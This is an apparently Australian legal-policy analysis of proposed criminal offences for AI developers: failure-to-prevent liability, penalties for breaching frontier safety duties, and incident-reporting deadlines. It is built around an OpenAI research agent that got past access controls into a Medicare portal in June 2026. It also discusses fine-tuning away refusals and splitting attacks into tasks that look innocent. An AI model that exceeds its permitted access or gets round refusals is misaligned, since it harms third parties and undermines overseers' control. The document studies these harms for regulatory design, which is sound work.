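The Act requires the minister to publish guidance on preventing bribery. The Attorney-General's Department's *Guidance on adequate procedures to prevent the commission of foreign bribery* (2024) has six elements: a control environment, the responsibilities of top management, risk assessment, communication and training, reporting, and monitoring and review. The guidance is not law, and a court decides whether a company's procedures were adequate.

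#### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is the greater of two amounts. The first is 100,000 penalty units, the units in which federal law sets fines. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026) gives the value of a unit as $364 for offences since 1 July 2026, so this amount is $36.4 million. The second is three times the value of the benefit that the associate obtained from the bribery or, if the court cannot determine that value, 10% of the company's annual turnover, including that of related companies.

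For the engineering company, with a group turnover of $2 billion and an offence after 1 July 2026, the calculation would be:

| What the court finds | Calculation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary gained $5 million | 3 × $5 million = $15 million, which is less than $36.4 million | $36.4 million |
| The subsidiary gained $50 million | 3 × $50 million | $150 million |
| The court cannot value the gain | 10% × $2 billion | $200 million |

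These are maximums, and a judge could impose much less. They are still far above the fine for a company under section 478.1, which was about $200,000 per offence in June.

### How well the model has worked

Parliament created section 70.5A because prosecutors had struggled with the ordinary bribery offence. That offence dates from 1999, but Hamman and Greiss counted only seven individuals and three companies convicted by 2023. Chambers reports no publicly confirmed enforcement action under the new offence as of October 2025, so drafters of an AI offence could not learn much from Australian courts about what "adequate procedures" means.

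Officials designing the AI offence may soon have other evidence from a review of the bribery reforms. The review must report by 31 December 2026 and is considering the reforms' effect on deterrence, enforcement and corporate practices, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Statutory Review of the Crimes Legislation Amendment (Combatting Foreign Bribery) Act 2024*. The same department is responsible for recommendation 8, so it would be strange for its officials to design the offence without reading that report.

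Australia based section 70.5A on section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, which covers bribery within Britain as well as bribery of foreign officials. The UK offence has a similar defence of adequate procedures, which the company must also prove. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that people generally agreed the offence had been "remarkably successful". Part of its purpose was to make companies improve their controls, so a small number of trials does not prove that the offence failed, though it does make success hard to measure.

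Since September 2025, Britain has also had an offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that these organisations risk unlimited fines if they do not have "reasonable" fraud prevention procedures. An organisation can be liable when an employee, agent or contractor commits fraud for its benefit, even outside the scope of that person's job. "Reasonable" is closer to the Australian review's wording than "adequate" is.

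The Australian Law Reform Commission considered extending the model in 2020, while an earlier version of the bribery bill was before parliament. Its *Recommendations* advise the government to consider applying the proposed offence to other federal crimes that might arise in international business, such as tax evasion, slavery, human trafficking, breaches of sanctions and the financing of terrorism.

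Those examples did not include hacking, and today's AI agents did not yet exist. The proposal supports the general idea that a company should have to prevent serious crimes by people working for it, but only weakly supports an AI offence, because every example involves a crime that a person could commit for the company. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) also recommended regulating companies mainly through civil rules, with criminal offences only where there was a particular reason, such as the level of potential harm. An offence covering AI attacks on hospitals would meet that condition more easily than one covering every unwanted visit to a website.

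### What counts as harmful conduct

Section 70.1 of the Code defines an associate as a person, so an AI agent that collects data for a company is not an associate, even if it "performs services" for the company. Simply adding AI models to the definition would achieve nothing, because the prosecution would have to prove that the model committed a crime, including the fault elements, and an AI model cannot commit one.

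Drafters could define harmful conduct in at least three ways.

#### Conduct that would be a crime if a person did it

Section 70.5A already contains a useful test for this definition. When an associate pays a bribe overseas, the court can ask whether the conduct would have been an offence in Australia. The Act calls this a "notional offence". An AI statute could similarly have the court ask whether the model's conduct would have been an offence if a person had done it.

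The difficulty is deciding what the imaginary person knew and intended. If the court ignores fault elements, innocent mistakes could be treated as crimes. An agent that enters the wrong income on a customer's loan application has made a false statement, but a human clerk who did the same by accident would not have committed fraud. Parliament could list only crimes whose physical elements are serious enough by themselves, such as unauthorised access to restricted data. Alternatively, it could tell the court to imagine a person who meant to do what the model did and knew the relevant facts.

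#### Conduct that causes a specified result

A statute could instead require death, serious injury or a large financial loss. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* describes an expert assessment that defined "moderate" harm as more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost. Those figures were for ranking national risks, and a threshold of ten deaths would be far too high for a criminal statute. One death or a $20 million loss might be workable.

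This definition is easy to understand, but liability would depend heavily on luck. Two developers could take the same careless risk, and only the one whose agent happened to reach a hospital on a busy night would face a charge. The definition would also cover harm from lawful conduct unless Parliament excluded such harm.

#### Conduct that creates a serious danger

Parliament could also make it an offence to fail to prevent conduct that creates a serious risk of specified harms, even if none occurs. Dangerous driving is a similar offence, since a driver can commit it without hitting anyone. But experts would often disagree about how dangerous an agent's conduct was, especially if somebody stopped it early.

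The definitions lead to quite different outcomes in practice. The table assumes a list of crimes that includes the hacking offences but not homicide, a results threshold of one death or a $20 million loss, and a danger test limited to risks to life and essential services.

| What the model does | Would be a crime if a person did it | Causes a specified result | Creates a serious danger |
|---|---|---|---|
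| Enters the Medicare statistics portal | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Breaks into a hospital's computers and switches off an alarm, which staff notice in time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, and the user dies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes lawful trades that lose an investor $30 million | No | Yes | No |

A list of crimes seems the best starting point. It is closest to existing failure-to-prevent offences, and developers could find out in advance which conduct they had to prevent. It would also cover the Medicare intrusion, which the other two definitions would probably miss. But a list that included every minor hacking offence would turn some trivial incidents into possible crimes. If parliament excluded trivial incidents by requiring serious harm, it might also exclude the June intrusion, since Albanese called its direct implications minor.

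#### The comparison with workplace safety

A company can be guilty of an offence even when no person is. If an unguarded machine injures a worker, for example, the employer can be guilty under workplace safety law of leaving it unguarded, even though the machine committed no crime.

Ed Santow, an industry professor at the University of Technology Sydney, made this comparison when he told Dynamic Business that civil penalties for AI companies would be more useful than criminal ones. He described a system in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to a criminal charge. The federal Work Health and Safety Act 2011 is stricter, because an employer can commit an offence by breaching a safety duty without being reckless.

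That Act also gives drafters a better starting point for "reasonable steps" than the bribery guidance does. It requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", which depends on how likely the danger is, how serious the harm might be, what the employer knew or ought to have known, which precautions were available and suitable, and finally their cost. A court could consider the same factors when a developer gives an AI agent access to the internet.

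### The June intrusion under the proposed offence

A new offence could not ordinarily apply to the June 2026 incident, but the incident is a good test of how one would work. Suppose an offence with the reviewers' three elements had been in force, and "harmful conduct" included anything that would be unauthorised access to restricted data if a person did it. OpenAI developed the model, and the model's conduct probably met that definition, although there are doubts about which files an access control protected. The outcome would then depend on OpenAI's precautions.

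#### What OpenAI ought to have known

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the intrusion or the earlier attempts in May. That matters a great deal under the existing hacking offences, but under a reasonable-steps test it could count against the company. If a routine search of its logs would have revealed an agent attacking a website in May, a court could find that OpenAI ought to have known about the danger by June, and that not looking was part of its failure to take reasonable steps.

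The court would still have to judge OpenAI by what it could have learned before the intrusion. That would include the ExploitGym research on its models' hacking abilities, published in May, but not the Hugging Face break-in in July.

The number of runs matters too, because a developer that runs a model billions of times has good reason to prepare for rare events. It would be enough that OpenAI should have expected some agents to try to get past access controls somewhere, even if it could not have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead one to a Medicare portal.

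#### Which precautions were reasonable

A prosecutor would probably start with the safeguards OpenAI had left off and point to how well its normal safety filters had worked in the ExploitGym tests. If OpenAI could easily have used the same filters on its research model, it would need a convincing reason for not doing so. It might have one, since filters designed for public products could have interfered with the training or failed to work on an experimental model.

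Network controls are another obvious candidate. Limiting the model to a short list of approved websites would have been safe, but it might have defeated the purpose of the training. Blocking requests that contained commands for a server would have restricted the model less, because a model doesn't need to send such commands to look up public statistics. OpenAI could also have let the model practise on stored copies of websites, though this would not have taught it to use live reporting tools.

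It would be unreasonable to expect a person to watch billions of runs, but automatic monitoring is more realistic. A program could have paused any run in which the agent changed its method after a website repeatedly refused it, and sent the record to an employee. A written instruction to respect access controls would have taken even less work, but it would have been a weak safeguard if OpenAI never tested whether the model obeyed it.

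OpenAI tightened network restrictions and widened monitoring after the incident. These changes suggest that such precautions were possible, but not that a reasonable developer would have had them in June, because companies often take extra care after an accident. The court would need to know how much the precautions cost, whether the technology was available in June and whether other developers were already using it.

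#### The evidence that would decide the case

The most useful documents would be records of the model's network settings and of which safeguards were off, and any risk assessment from before the run. Emails explaining why OpenAI chose those settings could help either side. A thoughtful assessment that proved wrong would be much better for the company than no assessment.

The agent's logs would show how many warning signs a monitoring program could have detected, and when. If the agent spent an hour trying to get in, an automatic system would have had time to stop it, but if it needed just two requests, only a filter that blocked them in advance would have worked.

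*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, warns that evidence is likely to be hard to collect because such conduct crosses borders. Missing logs could cause a prosecution to fail if it had to prove inadequate precautions beyond reasonable doubt. Requiring OpenAI to prove that its precautions were reasonable would give it a strong incentive to produce the logs.

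OpenAI's delay in telling Australia would matter less than the political reaction suggests, because an email in August could not have prevented an intrusion in June. The bribery offence works similarly. Under its final guidance, adequate procedures do not include self-reporting to the authorities, according to Global Compliance News.

On the public evidence, the prosecution would have a much stronger case under the proposed offence than under section 478.1. A court could well consider it unreasonable to run an experimental model on the live internet without full safeguards and miss the intrusion for about eight weeks. But the company has not published its precautions in enough detail for anyone to predict the verdict, and an unexpected failure of a good monitoring system would be quite different from having none.

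If parliament had copied the bribery fine, the maximum would have been at least $33 million, because a penalty unit was still worth $330 in June. The rest of the formula would have worked badly because it depends on the value of the offender's gain. If a court valued the stolen information at zero, the maximum would stay at $33 million, but if it could not value the information, it would use 10% of annual turnover, which could be far more for a company of OpenAI's size. An AI offence would need a formula based on something other than gain, since an agent can do great damage without earning its developer anything.

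### Objections to the offence

#### The test is too vague

The phrase "reasonable steps" gives developers little idea of what the criminal law requires of them. The Scrutiny of Bills Committee raised a similar concern about the 2017 bribery bill, which did not make clear whether a company that followed the minister's guidance could still be guilty. The committee accepted the then Attorney-General's reply that suitable procedures vary too much between companies for a legislated checklist, and that courts should decide where liability begins.

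The reply is weaker for AI because developers have only a few years' experience with AI agents, whereas companies have had decades to learn how to check a consultant's background or control overseas payments. A precaution that works on one AI model may also fail on the next. Parliament could reduce the uncertainty by linking the offence to the planned AI standards. Complying with an up-to-date standard could count strongly in a developer's favour without guaranteeing an acquittal, so developers could not ignore a danger just because the standard did not mention it. Some vagueness would remain, as it does in workplace safety law.

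#### Juries will judge with hindsight

Once an agent has broken into a hospital, people can easily assume that somebody should have stopped it. The law firm Ashurst raised a similar concern about the bribery bill, worrying that jurors would treat the bribe itself as proof that the procedures were not "adequate". It suggested procedures that were "reasonable in all the circumstances" instead. A Senate committee recommended that the government make clear that a bribe does not, in itself, prove that procedures were inadequate.

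The AI proposal already uses the word "reasonable", which deals with part of Ashurst's objection. Parliament could add that harmful conduct by a model does not, in itself, prove a failure to take reasonable steps. Jurors would also hear evidence about what developers knew at the time. Some hindsight would remain, as it does whenever courts decide whether somebody was careless.

AI makes the objection more serious because even developers may not understand why their models act as they do. Singh questioned whether criminal law can hold companies accountable for unpredictable behaviour, and Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, told Dynamic Business that it would be difficult to work out whether harms were foreseeable and to prove fault. They are right, but how difficult it would be depends on how precisely the developer must foresee the harm. Nobody could have predicted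 the exact commands that OpenAI's model sent to the Medicare server, but it is much easier to predict that a persistent agent will sometimes try to get past a barrier.

#### It will deter useful research

The model that entered the Medicare portal was a research model, so a research exemption would exclude the incident that led to the proposal. Without an exemption, developers might run fewer experiments. Small companies would probably suffer more than OpenAI, because they have less money for monitoring and lawyers.

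The offence would allow dangerous experiments if developers took reasonable precautions. A developer could test an agent's hacking skills on its own servers without endangering anyone else's. Some experiments need the live internet, and the offence would place a real burden on those. An overseas developer might block its experimental agents from Australian websites. That would protect the websites, but it wouldn't help Australian researchers who want to build such agents themselves.

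More worryingly, the offence could lead companies to stop looking for problems, or to stop publishing the ones they find. A paper like the one on ExploitGym could become evidence against the company that helped write it. The reasonable-steps test partly addresses this, because a developer that avoided testing could still be guilty over a danger it should have discovered. The test would not address the problem of a company that tests its models and hides the results.

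Australia had a similar argument about bribery. Earlier bills included deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors postpone prosecution while a company pays a penalty and improves its controls. Supporters said these would encourage companies to report themselves, while Labor senators objected that rich companies could buy their way out of punishment. Labor left the agreements out of the 2023 bill. If the government also rejects them for AI, the protection for disclosures in recommendation 4 will matter more.

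#### Companies will comply only on paper

If a company could establish a defence by writing a policy and training its staff once a year, while otherwise carrying on as before, the offence would produce documents instead of safer AI. Allens' *The time to assess your company's exposure to bribery and corruption risk* (2024), an Australian law firm's advice on the draft bribery guidance, warned that "check-box compliance programs" would not meet the Attorney-General's Department's expectations. Britain's guidance likewise calls for companies to implement and enforce their procedures effectively.

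No publicly known Australian case has tested these expectations, but compliance that exists only on paper may be easier to expose in AI than in bribery. A court cannot rerun the events behind a bribe to see whether better training would have stopped it. If a developer has kept the model, its settings and the logs, however, experts could run the same task with and without a proposed safeguard and count the intrusions. The results would vary, and the website might have changed, but the results would still be better evidence than a policy document. Such experiments would be possible only if the law required developers to keep this material.

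## Criminal penalties for serious breaches of the planned AI safety duties

The other option in recommendation 8 would punish a company for breaking one of the planned AI safety rules, whether or not its model had harmed anyone. A developer that refused to let outside experts examine its model could be guilty even if the model was safe. Prosecutors would probably find this easier to prove than a hacking offence, because people decide to refuse an inspection or skip a risk assessment. Parliament would have to decide which breaches deserve a conviction, and avoid giving companies a new reason to hide incidents.

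### The six duties and the regulator

Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, lists six duties the government is considering for frontier AI companies. The examples in the table are invented.

| Planned duty | A breach that might harm nobody |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | A company leaves an experimental model connected to the open internet for a week, and the model does nothing unusual |
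| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | A company starts a large training run without assessing the risks |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | A company reports a trivial intrusion a month late |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | A company gives evaluators a weaker model than the one it sells |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | A company quietly stops following the framework on its website |
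| Respond to updated standards and rules | A company keeps using a safety test after a new standard has replaced it |

A court could easily check whether a company published a framework or gave evaluators access. "Managing serious risks" is about as vague as "reasonable steps", so a criminal penalty for failing to do it would need more detailed rules. The last duty raises a different problem because the standards will change. Parliament would have to decide whether a regulator could create new criminal liability by revising a technical document, and how much time companies would get to adapt.

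The idea of compulsory reporting predates the political row over Medicare. On 18 September, before the Prime Minister's office had heard about the intrusion, cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the proposed national standards included safety arrangements for frontier models.

The government defines a frontier AI company as a developer of the most technologically advanced models. That is too vague for a criminal law, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it. The definition is also relative, so a company could drop out of it because a competitor released a better model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above US$500 million. Numerical thresholds like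 these go out of date, but a company can check them before it acts.

The government describes the companies that the planned duties would cover as operating in Australia, but does not say what "operating" means. OpenAI would presumably qualify because it sells products to Australians. A foreign laboratory with no Australian customers might not, even if its research agent hacked an Australian hospital.

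White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the planned regulator would monitor compliance and work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. It would have "significant" penalties available, but EconoTimes notes that the government has not given any amounts or estimated what compliance would cost. Australian regulators usually have to ask a court to order a large civil penalty. If parliament adds criminal penalties, the regulator would probably refer the worst cases to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who would apply the same two tests as for any other federal crime.

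### How workplace safety law grades a breach

A statute can punish breaches of the same duty at several levels. The federal Work Health and Safety Act 2011, for example, has three main offences for employers that fail in their duty to protect people from danger. The fines below are the maximums for a company after parliament raised them in December 2023, and exclude any later indexation.

| Offence | What the prosecution proves | Maximum fine |
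|---|---|---|
| Category 3 | The company failed to comply with its safety duty | About $700,000 |
| Category 2 | The failure also exposed someone to a risk of death, serious injury or serious illness | About $2.1 million |
| Category 1 | The company exposed someone to such a risk through criminal negligence or recklessness, without a reasonable excuse | $15 million |

A builder who puts up a scaffold without a guard rail may have committed a category 3 offence if the platform is knee-high, and probably a category 2 offence if it is ten metres up. If an inspector had warned the builder and he sent people up anyway, prosecutors could consider category 1, which can also carry up to 15 years in prison for an individual. None of these offences requires anyone to fall. A separate offence of industrial manslaughter applies to some deaths.

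All three categories are criminal. In the arrangement Ed Santow described to Dynamic Business, the lower level would be civil. Australian competition law already works like this for cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or share out customers. The same agreement can lead to a civil penalty or a criminal conviction, but a conviction requires proof that the company knew or believed that the agreement contained the forbidden terms. The maximum fine for a company is the same in both cases.

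Toby Walsh told the Guardian in November that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He may be right about fixed fines of a few million dollars, but making a fine criminal doesn't make it larger. A civil penalty of 10% of turnover would hurt OpenAI far more than a criminal fine of $200,000. For the company, the criminal tier mainly adds the stigma of a conviction. Walsh proposed making the people in charge criminally liable.

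### What could make a breach egregious

Drafters could use the company's state of mind to separate a serious breach from an ordinary one. A company that forgot to renew a safety assessment would pay a civil penalty, while one that deliberately skipped an assessment to release a model before a competitor would commit a crime. Recklessness about breaking the rules could also be enough for a criminal offence. The rules for attributing a state of mind to a company would be less of an obstacle here than for hacking, since senior managers usually decide when to release a model or whether to give evaluators access.

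The other test in workplace safety law is danger, and applying it to AI would keep trivial paperwork breaches out of the criminal courts. But a model's danger may be unknown, particularly if the company's breach was refusing an evaluation. Parliament could address this by treating a deliberate refusal as serious in itself.

Repeated breaches are hard to count. If one wrong network setting affects a million runs of an agent, a prosecutor might count a million breaches where the company would count one. A better test would be whether the company continued after the regulator had told it in writing to stop.

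Concealment is probably the easiest of these tests to justify. A company that deletes an agent's logs before an inspection can't blame the limits of AI safety research. In many situations, the Criminal Code already makes it an offence to knowingly give the federal government false or misleading information, so a new offence would matter most for companies that disclose nothing.

Any one of these tests can give a poor result on its own. A deliberate breach may be harmless, as when a company publishes its framework a day late to correct a typing error, while an honest mistake may be dangerous. A sensible offence would require intention or recklessness, together with either a risk of grave harm or an attempt to hide the breach.

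### OpenAI's four weeks of silence

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, Australian time, and the company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Nobody has set a deadline for a duty to notify the government "rapidly", and whether this delay would have broken such a duty depends on that deadline. Existing laws give an idea of the range of possible deadlines.

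| Time allowed | Existing rule that uses it | Deadline if the clock started on 12 August | OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | The most serious cyber incidents at Australian critical infrastructure | 12 or 13 August | About four weeks late |
| 72 hours | Ransom payments by many Australian businesses after a cyber attack | 15 August | 26 days late |
| 15 days | Critical safety incidents at AI developers under California's law | 27 August | 14 days late |
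| 30 days | Assessing a suspected breach of personal data under Australia's Privacy Act | 11 September | One day early |

These rules cover different events, and the table uses only their time limits. The 30-day limit is for investigating a suspicion, so it would poorly suit a duty of rapid notification. Tony Burke seems to want a much shorter limit. White quotes him as telling the press conference on 10 November that compulsory reporting would ensure that a report "occurs and occurs immediately".

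#### When the clock starts

The date from which the deadline is counted matters just as much. Somebody at OpenAI presumably noticed the intrusion before the team finished writing it up. If an analyst first saw it on 8 August, even a 30-day deadline counted from then would have expired on 7 September, and the email would have been three days late.

A law could instead start the time limit when a senior person finds out. No published document shows when OpenAI's executives first heard about the intrusion, so under that rule the email might have been prompt or very late. The rule would also reward a company whose engineers kept bad news from their managers. The Australian stock exchange's listing rules offer a partial solution. They treat a company as aware of information once one of its officers has it, or ought reasonably to have it, through doing their job. Under a similar test, an executive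 who never asked the security team what it had found could not claim ignorance for long.

An even stricter law could count the reporting period from when the company should have detected the incident. That period would go back to June, but the law would then punish poor monitoring as late reporting. It would be more honest to deal with poor monitoring through the planned duty to maintain security controls.

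If the reporting period began only at the end of an investigation, which is when OpenAI had wanted to report, companies would control their own deadlines. Workplace safety law avoids this by separating the first warning from the details. An employer must tell the regulator about a death, a serious injury or certain dangerous near misses immediately after becoming aware of them, by the fastest possible means. The regulator can then ask for written details within 48 hours. OpenAI could have met a similar rule by sending a two-sentence message in August.

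Companies facing a reporting deadline would also need a better place to send reports than the public inbox that OpenAI emailed. White reports that they would have to notify the new regulator, which could run a channel that someone monitors around the clock.

#### Whether the delay was egregious

The fault elements would be much easier to prove for the delay in reporting than for the intrusion. OpenAI's security staff knew about the incident from August, and the company has explained why it waited. OpenAI could not rely on having not read the reporting rules, because ignorance of the law is generally no excuse under the Criminal Code. If "egregious" meant only "deliberate", the four-week delay could well have been a crime under any deadline shorter than 29 days.

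The other tests point towards a civil penalty. OpenAI reported the Medicare incident before anyone in the government had discovered it, and nobody has published evidence that it destroyed records or meant to keep the incident secret permanently. The 29-day delay did create some danger, because Services Australia did not know it had a weakness to fix and a criminal could have found it too. But the portal held aggregate statistics. If it had held patients' records or controlled hospital equipment, the delay would look far worse and a criminal charge would be easier to justify.

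Under workplace safety law, the maximum fine for a company that failed to notify the regulator of an incident was only about $70,000 after the 2023 increases. That may be enough for an employer whose injured worker is likely to tell someone anyway, but it may be too low for an AI company if nobody else knows what its agent did.

### Why a company might stay silent

As quoted in Bot Mutiny, recommendation 3 would make it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents" (cyber incidents involving AI agents). This is so broad that it could cover an agent ignoring an instruction to use British spelling, and a company with billions of runs could overwhelm the regulator with such reports. A threshold is therefore unavoidable, but OpenAI's handling of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shows the risk of letting companies choose their own. A legal threshold could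 specifically include attempts to get past an access control, whether or not they succeed.

A reporting duty can fail even with a clear threshold if the penalty for silence is too low. Suppose a company finds that its agent broke into a business's server because of poor security controls. The penalty for the poor controls is $10 million, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will ever find out. If the company reports the break-in, it pays $10 million. If it stays silent, its expected cost is $1 million plus 10% of whatever penalty parliament sets for not reporting. That penalty would have to exceed $90 million before reporting became cheaper.

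Halving the $10 million penalty for companies that come forward would reduce that figure to $40 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 50%, with no discount, would reduce it to $10 million. Companies also care about their reputations and worry about employees talking to journalists, so they may report a breach even when staying silent would mean lower expected penalties. Still, heavier penalties for the original breach make silence more attractive unless something else changes.

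In October, Parliament's AI committee advised the Prime Minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could help uncover breaches. One with access to the logs might have learned of the Medicare intrusion when OpenAI's security team did. The proposal would be hard to carry out at a company whose main laboratories are in the United States, and the experts would need the right to report without the company's approval.

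Jason Kwon told the same committee that OpenAI would support a compulsory reporting framework. This support is useful to the government, but he is not reported to have supported criminal penalties for breaching the framework.

### What "limited use" protects

Recommendation 4 would instead make reporting less risky by protecting "AI developers and others" who disclose incidents. "Others" could include an employee, or an outside lab like Transluce that notices an agent attacking websites. The protection would be modelled on the existing "limited use" rules.

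Those rules were introduced in 2024 and are in the Cyber Security Act 2024 and the Intelligence Services Act 2001. They let an organisation affected by a cyber incident ask the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the Australian Signals Directorate for help without handing evidence to its regulators. For example, if thieves steal a clinic's patient records, the clinic can voluntarily tell the Directorate that it had not updated its software for two years. The Directorate can use this information to help the clinic and warn others, but generally not to help a regulator pursue the clinic for poor security.

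The protection is narrower than immunity, and it leaves prosecutors with several options:

- The restriction on using the information has an exception for enforcing the criminal law, so it does not stop the police from learning about a suspected crime.
- The police can use their ordinary powers to get the organisation's own logs and messages, and prosecutors can use those in court.
- Prosecutors generally cannot use the protected report itself as evidence against the organisation, but they can if the charge is that the report was false.

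If an OpenAI engineer had written in June that the agent was inside a government server and should carry on, a rule like this would still let police use that message if they obtained it from the company's files. But they could not simply rely on the admissions in OpenAI's report to the government.

Copying these rules for AI developers would be awkward because they mainly protect organisations that need help after something has gone wrong in their own systems. In the Medicare case, that organisation was Services Australia, and OpenAI's agent was the intruder. It is harder to argue that a developer in OpenAI's position deserves sympathy, but there is still a good reason to protect it, because the government may have no other way to learn what happened.

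Incident reports would also go to a different kind of body. Neither the Directorate nor the Coordinator is the regulator that could penalise a clinic, but the planned AI regulator would both receive reports and seek penalties. A promise not to use a report for enforcement would therefore restrict the same body that had read it. The government could have companies report to the AI Safety Institute instead, or keep the regulator's investigators separate from the staff who receive reports.

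Officials would also have to decide whether to protect only the report or both the report and any evidence police find because of it. The broader protection could amount to immunity for an incident like the one in June, because almost any evidence police gathered after September could be traced back to OpenAI's email. Under the narrower protection, prosecutors could start with the report, obtain the logs and build a case from them.

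The narrower version is the better choice if the government is serious about recommendation 8, and parliament could limit it to complete reports that arrive on time. A developer that reported within 72 hours would know that prosecutors could not use its report to convict it, but one that waited 29 days would not have that assurance. The protection should not cover the offence of reporting late, because a company could then report a year late and rely on that report to escape liability for the delay.

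## Who the new offences could reach

The failure-to-prevent option would apply to the company that developed an AI model, but not to a separate operator that deployed it or a user who instructed the agent. The reviewers, as quoted by Information Age, referred only to a company "responsible for developing an AI model". The planned safety duties are similarly narrow. Dynamic Business reports that they will bind frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Most Australian businesses that use AI agents are operators, so neither measure would change much for them.

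The June incident gave the reviewers little reason to think about operators, because OpenAI had both built the model and deployed it. The same was true at Hugging Face in July. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, reports that the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thinks existing law already makes whoever deployed an agent liable. He may be right about compensation, but a case in which one company had both roles is poor evidence for how to divide blame between a separate developer and operator.

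Some descriptions of the proposal are broader than its published wording supports. Avinash Singh told Taylor that the offence would hold "a company or individual" responsible. Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, told Dynamic Business that the new rules would have the most practical effect on AI already running inside businesses and government agencies. The Attorney-General's Department could still consider adding operators, and there are good reasons to include them.

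### Four cases

The table shows who could be guilty in four invented cases.

| Case | Existing hacking offences | Failure to prevent, as the reviewers described it | Penalties for breaking the safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Australian business's agent, built on a foreign model, breaks in unexpectedly | Probably nobody | The developer, if its precautions were poor | The developer, if it broke a duty |
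| A start-up modifies a downloaded model, which then breaks in unexpectedly | Probably nobody | The original developer, the start-up or both | The original developer, if the duties cover it |
| A user tells an agent to break in | The user | The developer, if its precautions were poor | The developer, if it broke a duty |
| An agent breaks in and nobody can identify its operator | Nobody, unless police find the operator | The developer, if prosecutors can prove whose model it was | The developer, if it broke a duty |

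#### An Australian business with a foreign model

Suppose a freight broker in Brisbane licenses an AI agent built on an American company's model and asks it to compare shipping rates. The agent finds a flaw in a competitor's website and uses it to copy prices from the competitor's private contracts.

The broker is probably not guilty under section 478.1 because, like the tenant whose agent took the rent figures, it neither intended nor knew about the break-in.

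Under the failure-to-prevent option, the broker could not be charged even if it had been the careless party. An agent's operator usually chooses its instructions, the accounts and software it can use, and how often a person checks its work. If the broker had given the agent a tool for probing websites and told it never to give up, a jury might acquit the developer because it had taken reasonable steps.

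Workplace safety law deals with this by giving several parties duties over the same danger. Each must take reasonable steps, to the extent that it can influence and control the danger. The manufacturer of a saw has to design a safe machine, and the employer has to keep the guard on and train the worker. An AI offence could divide responsibility the same way, with the developer responsible for the model and the broker for the tools and permissions it added.

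That law also imposes duties on importers, which gives inspectors somebody in Australia to pursue when the manufacturer is overseas. The idea is attractive for foreign models, but a small broker that rents a model over the internet can't examine how the developer trained it, whereas an importer can test a saw. A fair duty for the broker might be to read the developer's warnings, restrict the agent's access and stop using it after a serious incident.

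The six planned duties would not apply to the broker either. If it discovered the intrusion next month, it would have no duty under the plan to notify the government, and the developer might never find out.

#### A company that modifies a downloaded model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it.

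Suppose a Melbourne start-up downloads a foreign model and trains it further so that it no longer refuses to attack websites. The start-up sells it as an agent to companies that want to test their own security. One customer runs the agent on its own network, but the agent also gets into the server of a medical clinic in the same building.

Either company could be "responsible for developing" this model, and the reviewers' published wording does not make clear which. The European Union has faced a similar question, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold is easy to measure, but it would be a bad test for a criminal offence. Removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that computing power, so the start-up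 would not be responsible for removing them, even though that was the most important change.

A better test would be whether the modification made the harmful conduct more likely. The start-up would then be responsible for removing the model's refusals, and the original developer for dangers already present when it published the weights. The developer would have to take precautions before publication, because it cannot recall the copies. These might include testing how easily somebody could remove the safeguards.

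The existing offences are unlikely to cover the start-up, which wanted its customers to test their own systems and so lacked the criminal purpose that section 478.4 requires. Selling a model intending only that buyers snoop through restricted files is also not enough for section 478.4, because section 478.1, which covers such snooping, is not one of the serious computer offences (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). That seller might still be an accomplice if a buyer went ahead.

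The safety duties might apply to neither company. The start-up has not built one of the world's most advanced models, and the original developer may not do business in Australia.

#### A user who gives a criminal instruction

The user is the easiest person to convict under existing law. A sacked salesman who sends an AI agent into his former employer's database is already guilty of hacking, and neither option in recommendation 8 would add to his liability. But a failure-to-prevent offence could make the developer liable too.

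Suppose the salesman tells the agent that the database belongs to him, and the agent breaks in without checking. The developer would be guilty if a reasonable developer would have built the agent to refuse such requests or ask for proof. The foreign bribery offence, which the Parliament of Australia created in 2024, is narrower because it requires the associate to act for the company's profit or gain. A company is therefore not guilty when a contractor pays a bribe purely for his own benefit. The published wording on AI has no such requirement, so a developer could be guilty over a crime even if it earned nothing beyond the salesman's subscription fee.

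Developers already train models to refuse many requests, so exposing them to prosecution may be less harsh than it seems. Nobody prosecutes a carmaker when bank robbers drive away in its car, but a carmaker has no practical way to prevent that. The reasonable-steps test would have to recognise that refusals have limits. A clever criminal can divide a break-in into tasks that each look innocent, and a developer should not be guilty merely because one safeguard failed against somebody who worked hard to get around it.

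Existing law also covers people who encourage others to misuse agents. Someone who posts instructions for making an agent attack an airline's website and urges followers to use them could be guilty of incitement, provided they intend the followers to commit the offence. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW, incitement can be an offence even if the crime urged is impossible.

#### An operator nobody can identify

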